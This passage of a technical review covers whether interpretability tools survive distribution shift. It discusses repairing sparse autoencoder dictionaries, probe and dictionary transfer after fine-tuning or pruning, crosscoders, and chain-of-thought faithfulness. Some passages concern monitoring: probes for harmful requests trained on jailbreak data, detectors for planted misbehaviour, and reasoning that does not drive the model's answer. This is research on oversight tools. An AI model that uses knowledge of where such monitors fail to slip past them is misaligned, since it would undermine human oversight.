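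| Dictionary | Source text | Newer web text | Financial filings | Hallucination prompts | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | 5.89 | 6.17 | 9.79 | 9.97 | 10.8 |
| Pythia transcoder | 7.73 | 8.72 | 10.75 | 10.46 | 11.1 |
| GPT-2 SAE | 9.76 | 9.75 | 10.98 | 10.95 | 10.8 |
| Pythia SAE | 9.95 | 10.20 | 11.10 | 11.03 | 11.1 |

The transcoders fit the theory fairly well. Their gaps are moderate on source text, a little larger on newer web text, and much larger on filings and hallucination prompts. The SAEs fit it less well because their gaps are already near the maximum on their training text. On financial filings, the SAEs' main directions match the active subspace about as well as random directions would.

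### Rotating and refitting the dictionary

The repair, which Lim and colleagues call the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE), changes the decoder but not the encoder. Each feature therefore responds to each input as strongly as before, but its direction changes.

The first step rotates the dictionary into the target's active subspace:

W̃ = U_target Q U_dictᵀ W

Read from right to left, the formula takes each feature's coordinates in the dictionary's main subspace, rotates them by Q, and places them in the target's active subspace. The method picks the rotation that changes the dictionary least. It needs a sample of target activations but no labels.

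The second step refits the decoder so that the existing feature activations reconstruct the target activations as well as possible. One penalty discourages directions outside the active subspace, and another keeps the refitted decoder close to W̃. The problem has an exact solution, so this step requires no training.

The two-dimensional case shows why the second step is useful. Suppose the encoder measures each activation along the old direction, 30 degrees off, and b is zero. The average squared error is 3 with the original decoder. Rotating the decoder to the horizontal lowers it to 1.41, and refitting without penalties lowers it to 1.29. The refitted direction is about 4 degrees off the horizontal, so the gap is no longer exactly zero. The error remains 0.29 above the minimum of 1 because the encoder still measures the wrong direction.

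A fixed encoder could be a more serious limitation in some settings, because rotating the decoder can't correct an encoder that activates the wrong features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies a shift in which familiar concepts appear in new combinations. For instance, source examples contain concepts 1 and 2 together or 2 and 3 together, while target examples contain 1 and 3. When there were more concepts than dimensions, linear probes failed on new combinations and SAEs failed to recover the concepts. *Sparse coding*, which has no trained encoder and instead searches for the best combination of directions for each activation, did recover them.

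### What the evaluation measures

Lim and colleagues evaluate dictionaries with two versions of the removal test and a measure of reconstruction. All three involve replacing the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction.

*Normalised comprehensiveness* (the removal score below) measures how far the output falls when the researchers remove the 32 most important features:

(ℓ_full − ℓ_removed) / |ℓ_full − ℓ_empty|

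Each ℓ is the model's raw score (logit) for the token of interest. The three values come from the full reconstruction, the reconstruction without those 32 features, and the reconstruction with no features. If they are 10, 5, and 4, respectively, the result is 5/6, or about 0.83.

*Normalised AOPC* (area over the perturbation curve) averages the same fraction over removals of different sizes, from 1 feature to 128. *Change in cross-entropy* is the difference between the model's prediction error with and without the reconstruction. The error is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The researchers report the absolute value of the change, so zero is best. A value of 0.05 means that the typical probability of the correct token changed by about 5%.

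The researchers treat a higher removal score as better, but scores above 1 are hard to interpret. If removing the top 32 features lowered a token's logit from 10 to 1, the score would be 1.5, and the logit would be lower than with no features at all. The remaining features must therefore be lowering it. An increase in the score from 1.0 to 1.5 could mean that the top features were better chosen, that the remaining features lower the logit more, or both.

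The removal score can also rise while the reconstruction gets worse. Repairing the GPT-2 transcoder for hallucination prompts with 512 activations instead of the usual 2,048 raised the score from 0.963 to 1.034, but it also increased the change in cross-entropy from 0.0014 to 0.0383.

A related problem is that Lim and colleagues' removal test runs the model only on reconstructed activations. The test compares one reconstruction with another, so it does not count the loss of the reconstruction error e = h − ĥ as an effect of the edit. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping e when editing features, so that the edited activation is h + W(z′ − z), where z′ contains the edited feature activations. The measured effect then comes from the edit and not from the loss of e.

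### Results, and the source scores

The repair raised the transcoders' removal score in every setting. The first row of the table comes from a separate experiment on source text that the dictionaries were not trained on.

| Text | GPT-2, original | GPT-2, repaired | Pythia, original | Pythia, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1.011 | 1.109 | 0.746 | 0.820 |
| Newer web text | 1.017 | 1.494 | 1.091 | 1.354 |
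| Financial filings | 1.025 | 1.618 | 0.828 | 1.652 |
| Hallucination prompts | 0.737 | 0.963 | 1.021 | 1.693 |

The method is supposed to restore faithfulness that the dictionary lost in the new setting, and comparison with the source row shows whether it lost any. Without any repair, the removal score was lower than on source text in only one of the six target settings, GPT-2 with hallucination prompts, and higher in the other five. The AOPC scores follow the same pattern. The Pythia SAE's reconstruction hardly worsened either, as the change in cross-entropy was 0.0246 on source text and between 0.0170 and 0.0252 on the three target texts.

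The measurements show that the repair can raise the scores, but they don't support the researchers' claim that explanations generally fail to stay faithful under shift. The higher scores also don't prove that the dictionaries became more faithful, since some prompts may depend on fewer features.

The repair also raised the scores on source text, by 0.10 for GPT-2 and 0.07 for Pythia. The researchers suggest that even a sample from the same collection has its own geometry, but refitting a decoder might also raise this score on any text. The gains in the target settings were larger, between 0.23 and 0.82, so the repair probably corrects something specific to those texts. Some of the gain may come from tuning, because the researchers chose the subspace size and penalties separately for each setting while monitoring the removal score on target prompts not used in the final test.

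They also tested each step of the repair on the GPT-2 transcoder with hallucination prompts, using r = 32:

| Repair | Faithfulness gap | Removal score | Change in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63 | 0.74 | 0.0473 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 | – |
| Refitting only | 5.88 | 0.85 | 0.0058 |
| Both | 1.59 | 0.96 | 0.0014 |

Closing the gap produced the worst score, which suggests that the gap is not the whole cause of unfaithfulness. Refitting without rotation achieved half of the total gain in the removal score and about 90% of the improvement in cross-entropy, while leaving most of the gap in place. Rotation still seems to help as a starting point for refitting.

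One likely reason for the low score is that rotation forces all 24,576 feature directions into a 32-dimensional subspace and discards the rest of the dictionary. When the researchers kept 512 of the 768 dimensions for the GPT-2 SAE, rotation alone raised the removal score in all three settings, including from 0.796 to 0.871 on newer web text. So rotation can work without refitting, but its effectiveness depends on more than the size of the gap.

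The repair helped the largest model in the study, Llama-3.1-8B, much less. Lim and colleagues applied it to a public SAE with about 131,000 features and tested it on hallucination prompts. The removal score rose from 0.7892 to 0.7936, AOPC rose from 0.572 to 0.597, and the change in cross-entropy fell from 0.0652 to 0.0602. The main comparisons have no error bars and the trained methods used a single random seed, so the 0.004 rise in the removal score could easily be chance. All three models are much smaller than current frontier systems, and the results give little reason to expect large gains on systems of that size.

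### Google DeepMind's negative results

Researchers can also evaluate a dictionary by using it for a practical task in a new setting. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*. They trained probes to detect whether a user's request to Gemma 2 9B had a harmful purpose.

Researchers expected sparse autoencoder features to transfer better than raw activations. A probe trained on raw activations can give a little weight to thousands of accidental patterns, whereas a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should have fewer chances to learn shortcuts.

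The training set had 4,046 examples, which combined harmful and harmless requests with four jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's refusals) and two instructions that made a harmful text innocuous, such as asking how many words it contained. The target set had 3,850 examples, with requests from other collections, two new jailbreaks, and two new innocuous instructions, such as repeating the text in capitals.

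The plain probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on new source examples and over 0.999 on the target set. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data well. Probes using about 20 features were nearly perfect on source examples but distinctly worse on the target set, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap to the plain probe.

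Smith and colleagues also trained plain probes on the SAE's reconstructions. On source examples, these scored 0.0018 lower than probes trained on the original activations. On target examples, they scored 0.048 lower, a gap about 27 times as large. Training the SAE further on chat reduced the target gap only to 0.039. Smith and colleagues suggest that the SAE discards relevant information. Alternatively, the information may survive, and the probe may have learned a worse direction from the source reconstructions. Training a probe on target reconstructions could help distinguish these explanations.

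The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAEs because the plain probe scores over 0.999, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The deception probes discussed earlier would have provided a harder test of generalisation and a weaker baseline. The plain probe also benefited from SAEs, because the researchers had used SAE features to find and remove misleading cues from the data. For example, one of the best features for separating the two original collections responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions.

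Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment didn't test how well SAEs decompose activations. He argued that even with a perfect dictionary, a probe that uses a few features might not generalise better than one that uses all the activations. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the features and decide which ones the probe may use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a large difference between the two probes still suggests that the SAE hasn't found the right concepts, either because the SAE is poor or because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model.

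If harmful intent isn't one of the model's own concepts, a faithful dictionary might not contain a feature for it. Lamsiyah and colleagues say that features can be useful for a task without being faithful to the model's computation, and vice versa. The DeepMind results are therefore strong evidence about the features' usefulness for this task, but weaker evidence about their faithfulness.

### Other tests of SAE features

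*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of tasks, comparing SAE probes with standard methods on many datasets. With plenty of balanced data, adding SAE probes to the methods the researchers could choose from slightly lowered performance. SAEs sometimes performed better on individual datasets, but the published abstract reports no combination of SAE and standard methods that consistently beat a combination of standard methods alone. According to Smith and colleagues, plain probes also performed better in the tests with a distribution shift.

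In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, lead researchers Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels add that reconstruction loss may not be a good guide to performance on tasks people care about. If they are right, the improvements in cross-entropy after a repair wouldn't show that the dictionary had become more useful.

Heindrich and colleagues, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), looked for features that indicate whether a question is answerable. On the source data, the best single features reached an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with 0.9 for plain probes. A few features matched the plain probes on one new dataset, and a few did well on another where the plain probes did badly. A developer would still need a way to pick these features in advance, because most features that did well on the source data didn't transfer.

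Image models provide some evidence in favour of SAEs. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that classifiers built on SAE features did better on shifted images than classifiers built on the original activations, except for one type of network, ResNet. The researchers speculate that training the SAE on ImageNet first made the later classification easier. If so, the advantage might come from the additional training rather than from the features being closer to the model's own concepts.

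In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs may be worse for acting on concepts people can already name, but are especially useful for finding concepts nobody has thought of. This distinction offers a way to reconcile the mixed results, and the question-mark feature fits it. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods without an SAE could also reveal such shortcuts, so discovery isn't a unique advantage of SAEs.

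### Retraining, boosting and the model's own text

The most direct response to a new setting is to train the dictionary on text from it. Lim and colleagues compared their repair with four methods that do some form of additional training:

- **Further training** continues from the existing dictionary on target activations.
- **Retraining** starts again from scratch on target activations.
- **SAEBoost** keeps the old dictionary and trains a second one on the part of each target activation that the first fails to rebuild. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two.
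- **FaithfulSAE** trains a dictionary on text that the model itself generates without a prompt, so it needs no text from the target setting.

The table gives the removal scores for transcoders on newer web text, financial filings and hallucination prompts, in that order.

| Method | Tokens used | GPT-2 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dictionary | – | 1.017, 1.025, 0.737 | 1.091, 0.828, 1.021 |
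| Further training | 5 million | 0.984, 1.117, 0.579 | 1.249, 0.860, 1.502 |
| Retraining | 100 million | 1.118, 1.034, 0.528 | 1.315, 0.821, 1.393 |
| SAEBoost | 100 million | 1.476, 1.542, 0.921 | 1.296, 1.297, 1.530 |
| FaithfulSAE | 100 million | 1.186, 1.134, 0.740 | 1.056, 0.822, 1.171 |
| Rotation and refitting | About 2,000 | 1.494, 1.618, 0.963 | 1.354, 1.652, 1.693 |

SAEBoost was the strongest alternative overall and sometimes came close to the repair, but it was less reliable on SAEs. For GPT-2, it scored below the original dictionary on newer web text (0.786 compared with 0.796) and filings (0.650 compared with 0.667). Retraining did better in those cases, and it slightly beat the repair for the Pythia SAE on newer web text (1.681 compared with 1.677).

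More target data didn't always help. The retrained GPT-2 transcoder did worse on hallucination prompts than the original, with its change in cross-entropy rising from 0.0473 to 0.2763. The researchers caution that retraining isn't an upper limit on performance, because it can distort features that the original dictionary had learned well. FaithfulSAE improved the transcoder scores in four of six cases, but mostly by modest amounts. Gains this small make sense if the model's own text is more like its training data than like financial filings. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, who tuned their own method to each target but kept the original settings for retraining.

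The clearest advantage of the repair is speed. It took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2, compared with about 39 minutes for each of the three methods that used 100 million tokens. For Pythia, it took 2.9 seconds, compared with about four hours for each of those methods. For Llama, it took about 30 seconds, compared with nearly five and a half hours of further training. These times exclude the search for good settings, which a developer would have to repeat for each new kind of text.

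When the target setting is chat, Smith and colleagues recommend training an existing dictionary further on a modest amount of chat data. In their probing tests, retraining from scratch had no clear advantage over this. Replacing some features with random new ones before the further training, or including the probe's training prompts in the data, also made little difference.

After retraining from scratch, people also have to work out again what each feature means, and removal scores don't measure this extra work. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that SAEs are unstable in practice, so separate training runs can produce different features. Feature 500 in the new dictionary may be unrelated to feature 500 in the old one. SAEBoost keeps the old features, so people only have to interpret the added ones.

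Rotation and refitting keep each feature's number and the inputs that activate it, but they change its direction, and its effect on the output depends on that direction. In one example, Lim and colleagues examined three GPT-2 features on a prompt whose next word was "American". They measured how much more the features directly favoured nationality words than unrelated words. The total was −0.55 with the original dictionary and +1.39 after the repair.

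The change in that example is larger than usual, because the researchers chose the three features for their strong effects after the repair. When they chose features with the original dictionary on source text, the average preference on new hallucination prompts rose only from 1.31 to 1.39 for nationality words, from 1.68 to 1.72 for first names, and from 1.18 to 1.27 for professions. Between 93% and 96% of the individual contributions kept their sign, so the old labels probably still fit most of these features, but a developer would have to check the rest.

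## Explanation tools after the model has been fine-tuned or compressed

Unlike training a dictionary on new text, fine-tuning and compression change the language model's weights θ, so an existing probe or dictionary was fitted to a slightly different model. Fine-tuning can also make the model less reliable on data unlike the fine-tuning data, and the reason for this helps predict how the tools will be affected.

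### Feature distortion

Engineers who adapt a pretrained image network to a new task often give it a new last layer, which turns features into an answer. They can then train only that layer or the whole network. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that training the whole network usually gives better results on the new task's own data but can give worse results on data from other sources.

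For example, suppose the correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and the pretrained network computes one feature, x₁ + x₂. The last layer only has to multiply that feature by 2. Suppose also that x₂ is zero in every training example for the new task.

Training only the last layer gives a multiplier of 2, which is correct for all inputs. Training everything, with the multiplier starting at zero, changes both the multiplier and the feature's weight on x₁, but not its weight on x₂, because x₂ is zero in every training example. With very small steps, training ends with a multiplier of 1.25 and the feature 1.60x₁ + x₂, so the network computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. This is correct on all the training data but wrong whenever x₂ isn't zero.

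Kumar and colleagues call this *feature distortion*. They prove that in linear networks with perfect pretrained features, the error on new directions stays above zero throughout training, so stopping early doesn't remove it. They then trained classifiers on six image collections and tested them on ten shifted ones. For example, they trained one classifier on sketches and tested it on photographs, clip art and paintings. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

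| Training | Same kind of data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Last layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Last layer first, then whole network | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Training the whole network did worse than training only the last layer on eight of the ten shifted datasets. The two exceptions closely resemble the training data. Most of the average gap comes from three datasets. On the other seven, training only the last layer did better by only about 1.2 points on average.

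Kumar and colleagues recommend the remedy in the last row. In the example, training the last layer first gives a multiplier of 2. This reduces the error to zero, so training the whole network afterward changes nothing.

Their measurements support the explanation, but less neatly than the example suggests. On one set of animal photographs, training the whole network moved the features of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar images, as predicted, but the difference was small (an average of 0.0188 compared with 0.0167).

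Another remedy is to average the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α)θ_old + αθ_new

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the new training to keep. Averaging makes sense only if the old network could already do the task to some extent, because an untrained last layer adds nothing useful.

Kumar and colleagues tested only image models. A developer who turns a language model into a chat assistant normally keeps its output layer, so the theory predicts less distortion than with a new, randomly initialized layer. But their results don't show how much accuracy today's language models lose when fine-tuned.

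### Probes on a fine-tuned model

A probe fitted to the old model, like an old last layer, has fixed weights while its input features change. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested probes for harmful requests fitted to four *base models*, which are trained mainly to predict text and here had 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model made by *distillation*, which here means fine-tuning on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

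The test prompts used the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. But the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on these prompts, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on 2,474 prompts from other collections.

A 30-degree rotation can have only a small effect on how well a probe separates safe and unsafe prompts. If the average scores of the two groups are three standard deviations apart (d′ = 3) and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, the AUROC is 0.983. A probe that is 30 degrees off keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of that distance, which lowers the AUROC to 0.967. In the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the distance, more than expected from the rotation alone.

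The probes' faults also transferred. In one collection, the transferred probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting alarming language.

Tsatsos fed the models plain text, without the markers that normally surround a user's message to a chat model. This may have made transfer easier. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes moving probes for a text's authorship between base models and their *post-trained* versions (after chat training and similar steps). At positions within the text, moving the probes lowered d′ by an average of at most 0.15 at any depth. For a probe with d′ = 2, a drop of 0.15 would lower the AUROC from 0.921 to 0.905.

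The probes transferred only partly at the last position, where the model forms its answer, and hardly at all for Gemma 3 4B on newspaper text. Probes trained and tested on the same version of the model could still detect authorship there, so post-training had rearranged the information rather than removed it.

Whether a direction found in a base model still works after post-training also depends on the concept it represents. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared directions in base and post-trained models. The direction from false to true statements was very similar in both, and the base model's version could influence the post-trained model. The direction linked to refusing harmful requests was different, and the base model's version had only a limited effect on the post-trained model.

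These results don't contradict those of Tsatsos, whose probes detect whether a request is harmful, not whether the model will refuse it. Developers use post-training to teach refusal, so a base model may contain only a rough version of the refusal direction.

### Dictionaries on a chat model

Researchers already use dictionaries trained on one version of a model to study other versions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o, then used it to interpret the activations of post-trained versions.

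In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They trained dictionaries on six base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and measured the share of variance that the reconstructions missed. Switching the base model's input from general text to chat text raised that share by about 5%, while also switching to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%.

Dictionaries trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, despite having a quarter as much training data. The transferred dictionaries lost very little performance on Qwen2.5 models. Galichin and colleagues think this is because Qwen's base models had already been trained on many conversations.

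A dictionary can transfer with little loss even if it was poor to begin with. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B raised prediction error by 0.8631 in the base model and 0.8860 in the chat model. The two figures are close, but each means the typical probability of the correct next token fell by more than half.

Transfer can also fail. Tsatsos reviews an earlier experiment in which a dictionary from the first Gemma 2B reconstructed its chat model poorly. Chat training had changed that model's weights unusually much, so the size of the weight change may be a useful warning sign. In the same experiment, a dictionary from the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat model. This comparison excluded the fewer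 than 1% of activations that were unusually large, which the base dictionary couldn't reconstruct.

### Does fine-tuning create new mechanisms?

Explanation tools built for a base model should remain useful if fine-tuning mostly reuses what the model already has, but a dictionary learned from the base model will have no features for any new mechanisms that fine-tuning creates.

Two experiments that Tsatsos summarises support reusing explanation tools after fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues (2024) traced how a model keeps track of which object has which property, and found that the same components did this after fine-tuning, only more strongly. Jain and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on simple artificial tasks and found that this made a small change on top of the models' existing abilities.

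Galichin and colleagues also argue for reusing the base model's dictionary. They ran the base and chat models on the same text and selected the roughly 13% to 17% of tokens where the two models' activations differed most. On these tokens, the base dictionary's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was, and its squared error was 0.3 to 0.7 times as large. Only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. They conclude that fine-tuning changes when existing features activate, which they call *feature drift*.

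They found a similar pattern for refusal. Some features of the base dictionary responded to harmful requests mainly in the chat model, and editing the chat model's activations along a combination of these features changed how often it refused. But the best combination of 64 features left 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained. Some of the remainder could be new, but a base dictionary can't show whether it is, because anything the dictionary has no feature for appears only as reconstruction error.

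Du and colleagues found evidence for new mechanisms by moving activations between models. They gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one activation with the corresponding activation from a true statement about Paris. If the model then classified the statement as true, that activation carried relevant knowledge. The locations of these activations were almost the same before and after post-training, with correlations above 0.97 in the Llama models.

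When Du and colleagues put a base model's activations into its post-trained version, the replacement nearly always worked. Putting the post-trained model's activations into the base model often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge and develops new ones. The post-trained model may instead store the same knowledge in a form the base model can't use.

The two views are compatible if fine-tuning reuses most mechanisms and adds a few. Those few could matter most to someone who monitors the model.

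### Crosscoders

Instead of reusing an old dictionary, researchers can train a *crosscoder*, a single dictionary for both versions of a model. Each feature j has one activation fⱼ for a given input but two directions, one per model:

ĥ_base = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,base + b_base  
ĥ_chat = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,chat + b_chat

If a feature's base direction has zero length, the base model seems not to have that feature. Researchers took such "chat-only" features to be concepts that fine-tuning had introduced. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of them are artefacts of the usual training penalty, which is proportional to

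fⱼ (‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,chat‖)

The penalty can shrink a real direction to zero, which Minder and colleagues call *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model, the feature's activation is 1, and the penalty is 1 per unit of length. For the base model, training minimises (0.5 − a)² + a, where a is the length of the direction, and the best length is 0. For the chat model, it minimises (1 − c)² + c, and the best length is 0.5. The concept then appears to exist only in the chat model, although the base model has it at half the strength.

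The other artefact, *latent decoupling*, can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. One shared feature with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2, the same as the total for a chat-only feature and a separate base-only feature, each of length 1. The crosscoder's training therefore does not favour the shared feature.

Minder and colleagues propose two corrections. The first, *latent scaling*, checks a crosscoder that has already been trained. It finds the multiple of a feature's chat direction that best fits the base model's activations, finds the same for the chat model, and divides the base multiple by the chat multiple. In the shrinkage example, the multiples are 1 for the base model and 2 for the chat model, which gives the correct ratio of 0.5. A feature that really is specific to the chat model should have a ratio near zero.

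Their other correction, *BatchTopK*, changes the training by replacing the penalty with the Top-K limit on active features, applied across a batch of texts. Splitting a shared concept into two features then uses two of the active features allowed by the limit instead of one.

They trained both kinds of crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The standard crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed the latent-scaling checks. Most of the chat-only features from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed, including some that responded when a user stated something false or asked about the model's own experiences.

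Minder and colleagues tested whether the features affected predictions by adding their chat directions to the base model's activations and passing the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the gap between the resulting predictions and the real chat model's. Near the start of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. All the crosscoder's features together closed 78% of the gap near the start but only 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct held at least as much of the difference between the models as the part it reconstructed.

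Crosscoders can't show whether fine-tuning creates new concepts because, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge, they can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now activates in different situations. Each feature has the same activation fⱼ for both models, so it can't be on in one and off in the other. If a concept from the base model starts activating on new inputs after chat training, the crosscoder may represent this with a chat-only feature. Some chat-only features could therefore reflect feature drift.

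### Pruned models

*Pruning* saves memory and computation by setting some of a model's weights to zero. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, pruned half of the weights in the main layers of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They used WANDA, which scores each weight by its size times the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest scores. For example, WANDA would remove a weight of 2 on an input of size 1 (score 2) before a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 10 (score 5).

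On the pruned Gemma model, they compared the original dictionary, a copy with 25% of its weights removed, and a dictionary retrained on the pruned model. The table shows results for the residual stream, the running total of layer outputs that passes through the model. Higher is better in every row.

| Measure | Original | Original, 25% pruned | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.883 |
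| Model's predictions preserved | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| Changing a city's country alone | 0.583 | 0.563 | 0.642 |
| Changing a Nobel laureate's birth country alone | 0.792 | 0.804 | 0.632 |

The original dictionary remained usable. The retrained one rebuilt the activations slightly better but preserved the model's predictions slightly less well. Neither dictionary was consistently better on the tests in the last two rows, which check whether editing features can change one fact without changing related facts.

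In Gupte and colleagues' results, the retrained dictionary explained more variance than the 25% pruned one at all three places they tested, so their figures don't support their conclusion that the pruned dictionary matched or beat it on every measure. Pruning also barely improved quality, since the original dictionary did about as well as the pruned one.

Some of their results for the MLP blocks may not be comparable. The model's prediction error without any dictionary should be the same in each comparison, but it is 5.056 in the original dictionary's results and 3.125 in the others. All the dictionaries were also scored on the pruned model, so the figures don't show how much pruning worsened the original dictionary's performance.

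### Which tools can be reused

The evidence supports reusing some tools after some changes to the model. "Not tested" in the table means no study discussed here tested that combination.

| Change to the model | Probes and other directions | Dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Chat training | Usually worked within the text, less well where the answer forms; refusal directions transferred poorly | Usually worked with a small loss; failed for the first Gemma 2B |
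| Distillation | Worked in four model families | Not tested |
| Pruning half the weights | Not tested | Worked in two small models |
| Storing weights less precisely (quantisation) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Not tested | Not tested |

Tsatsos loaded the largest models with 4-bit weights, but both trained and tested the probes on these quantised models, so this didn't test whether probes trained before quantisation still work afterwards. Tsatsos also studied models trained by reinforcement learning alone, but their activations were almost identical to the base models', so these results couldn't establish whether a probe still works when activations change meaningfully.

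Switching to a different base model is harder. Tsatsos cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), whose directions for detecting planted misbehaviour worked across models with the same base but not across different bases. One possible solution is to learn a conversion between the two models' activations. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used a linear map plus a constant to transfer dictionaries between language models of different sizes.

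A developer who has kept the labelled examples for a probe can use them to test it on each new version of the model. Checking a dictionary's reconstruction is easier because it needs no labels, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that the features still mean the same thing. If someone named a feature after the texts that activated it in the base model, feature drift could make the name wrong in the chat model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a more basic problem with some overall scores for dictionaries, which in several tests were similar for trained models and models with random weights. A score that stays nearly the same after fine-tuning may therefore be insensitive to changes in the model.

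## Written reasoning as an explanation in new tasks and languages

Probes and dictionaries depend on the data and the model that researchers fitted them to. A chain of thought needs no such fitting, because a language model writes new reasoning for every question, whatever the subject or language. But the answer may depend on the reasoning in one setting and not in another. For example, a model may have to work through an algebra problem step by step but recall the capital of France directly, in which case any reasoning it writes about the capital makes no difference to its answer.

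### Changing the reasoning

To find out whether an answer depends on the reasoning, researchers use a version of the removal test. They let the model reason and answer, alter the reasoning, and measure how probable the original answer is afterwards. Write x for the question, a for the original answer, c for the reasoning and c′ for the altered reasoning. The probabilities before and after are

z = P(a | x, c) and z′ = P(a | x, c′)

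Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, used four alterations, which they adapted from a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues:

- They cut off the reasoning after the first third.
- They replaced every character with a dot.
- They had a second language model replace one word with its opposite.
- They had the second model paraphrase the first three quarters of the reasoning, and the original model then completed it.

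The simplest measure of the effect is the difference z − z′. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.96, and a one-word mistake in the reasoning lowers this to 0.24, a difference of 0.72. In a language the model handles less well, the probability might fall from 0.60 to 0.15, a difference of 0.45, although the mistake divided the probability by four both times. Resck and colleagues therefore mainly use log z − log z′, which is 1.39 in both cases. They also record whether a different answer becomes the most probable.

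A large fall shows that the answer depended on the altered text, but a small fall is harder to interpret. A model that used its reasoning may be able to work out the missing part again, as it may when single steps are removed.

The paraphrasing test is ambiguous in another way. Lanham and colleagues intended their paraphrases to keep the meaning of the reasoning. If the answer changed, the model must have relied on the wording rather than the content, which would count against faithfulness. Resck and colleagues count a changed answer as evidence that the model uses its reasoning, because their paraphrases altered the text a good deal and changed the answer in 16% of cases, twice as often as the one-word mistakes did.

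### Reliance on different tasks

A model can depend heavily on its reasoning in one task and hardly at all in another. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They corrupted one step of the reasoning, deleted all later steps, and measured the margin m, which is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its highest score for a wrong one. Their measure is the percentage of the margin that disappears:

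100 × (m − m′) / |m|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the result is 75%. If it rises from 4 to 6, the result is −50%, and the model has become more confident without the correct reasoning. (Ye and colleagues first divide both margins by a constant meant to make different models comparable, but the constant cancels out.)

When the researchers corrupted its reasoning, DeepSeek-Coder lost over 96% of its margin on arithmetic word problems but only 20.6% on logic puzzles. A developer who had tested it on arithmetic would therefore have greatly overestimated how much it relied on its reasoning elsewhere. Llama 3.1 8B lost most of its margin on both tasks. Gemma 2 9B solved 99% of the logic puzzles, but corrupting its reasoning increased its margin by 52.5%.

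The high arithmetic scores partly result from the test's design. When the researchers delete everything after a corrupted step, they also delete later calculations that the model would need for the answer. The measure therefore combines the effect of the mistake with the effect of cutting the reasoning short.

### Expert labels

People can also read and judge the reasoning without altering it, as two experts did for *FaithCoT-Bench*. Shen and colleagues collected 1,183 chains from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experts labelled each chain independently, discussed those they disagreed on or felt unsure about, and then checked each other's labels. They discarded any chain they still disagreed on. Their final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But they reached it after discussing and discarding chains, so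 it doesn't show how often two experts working alone would agree.

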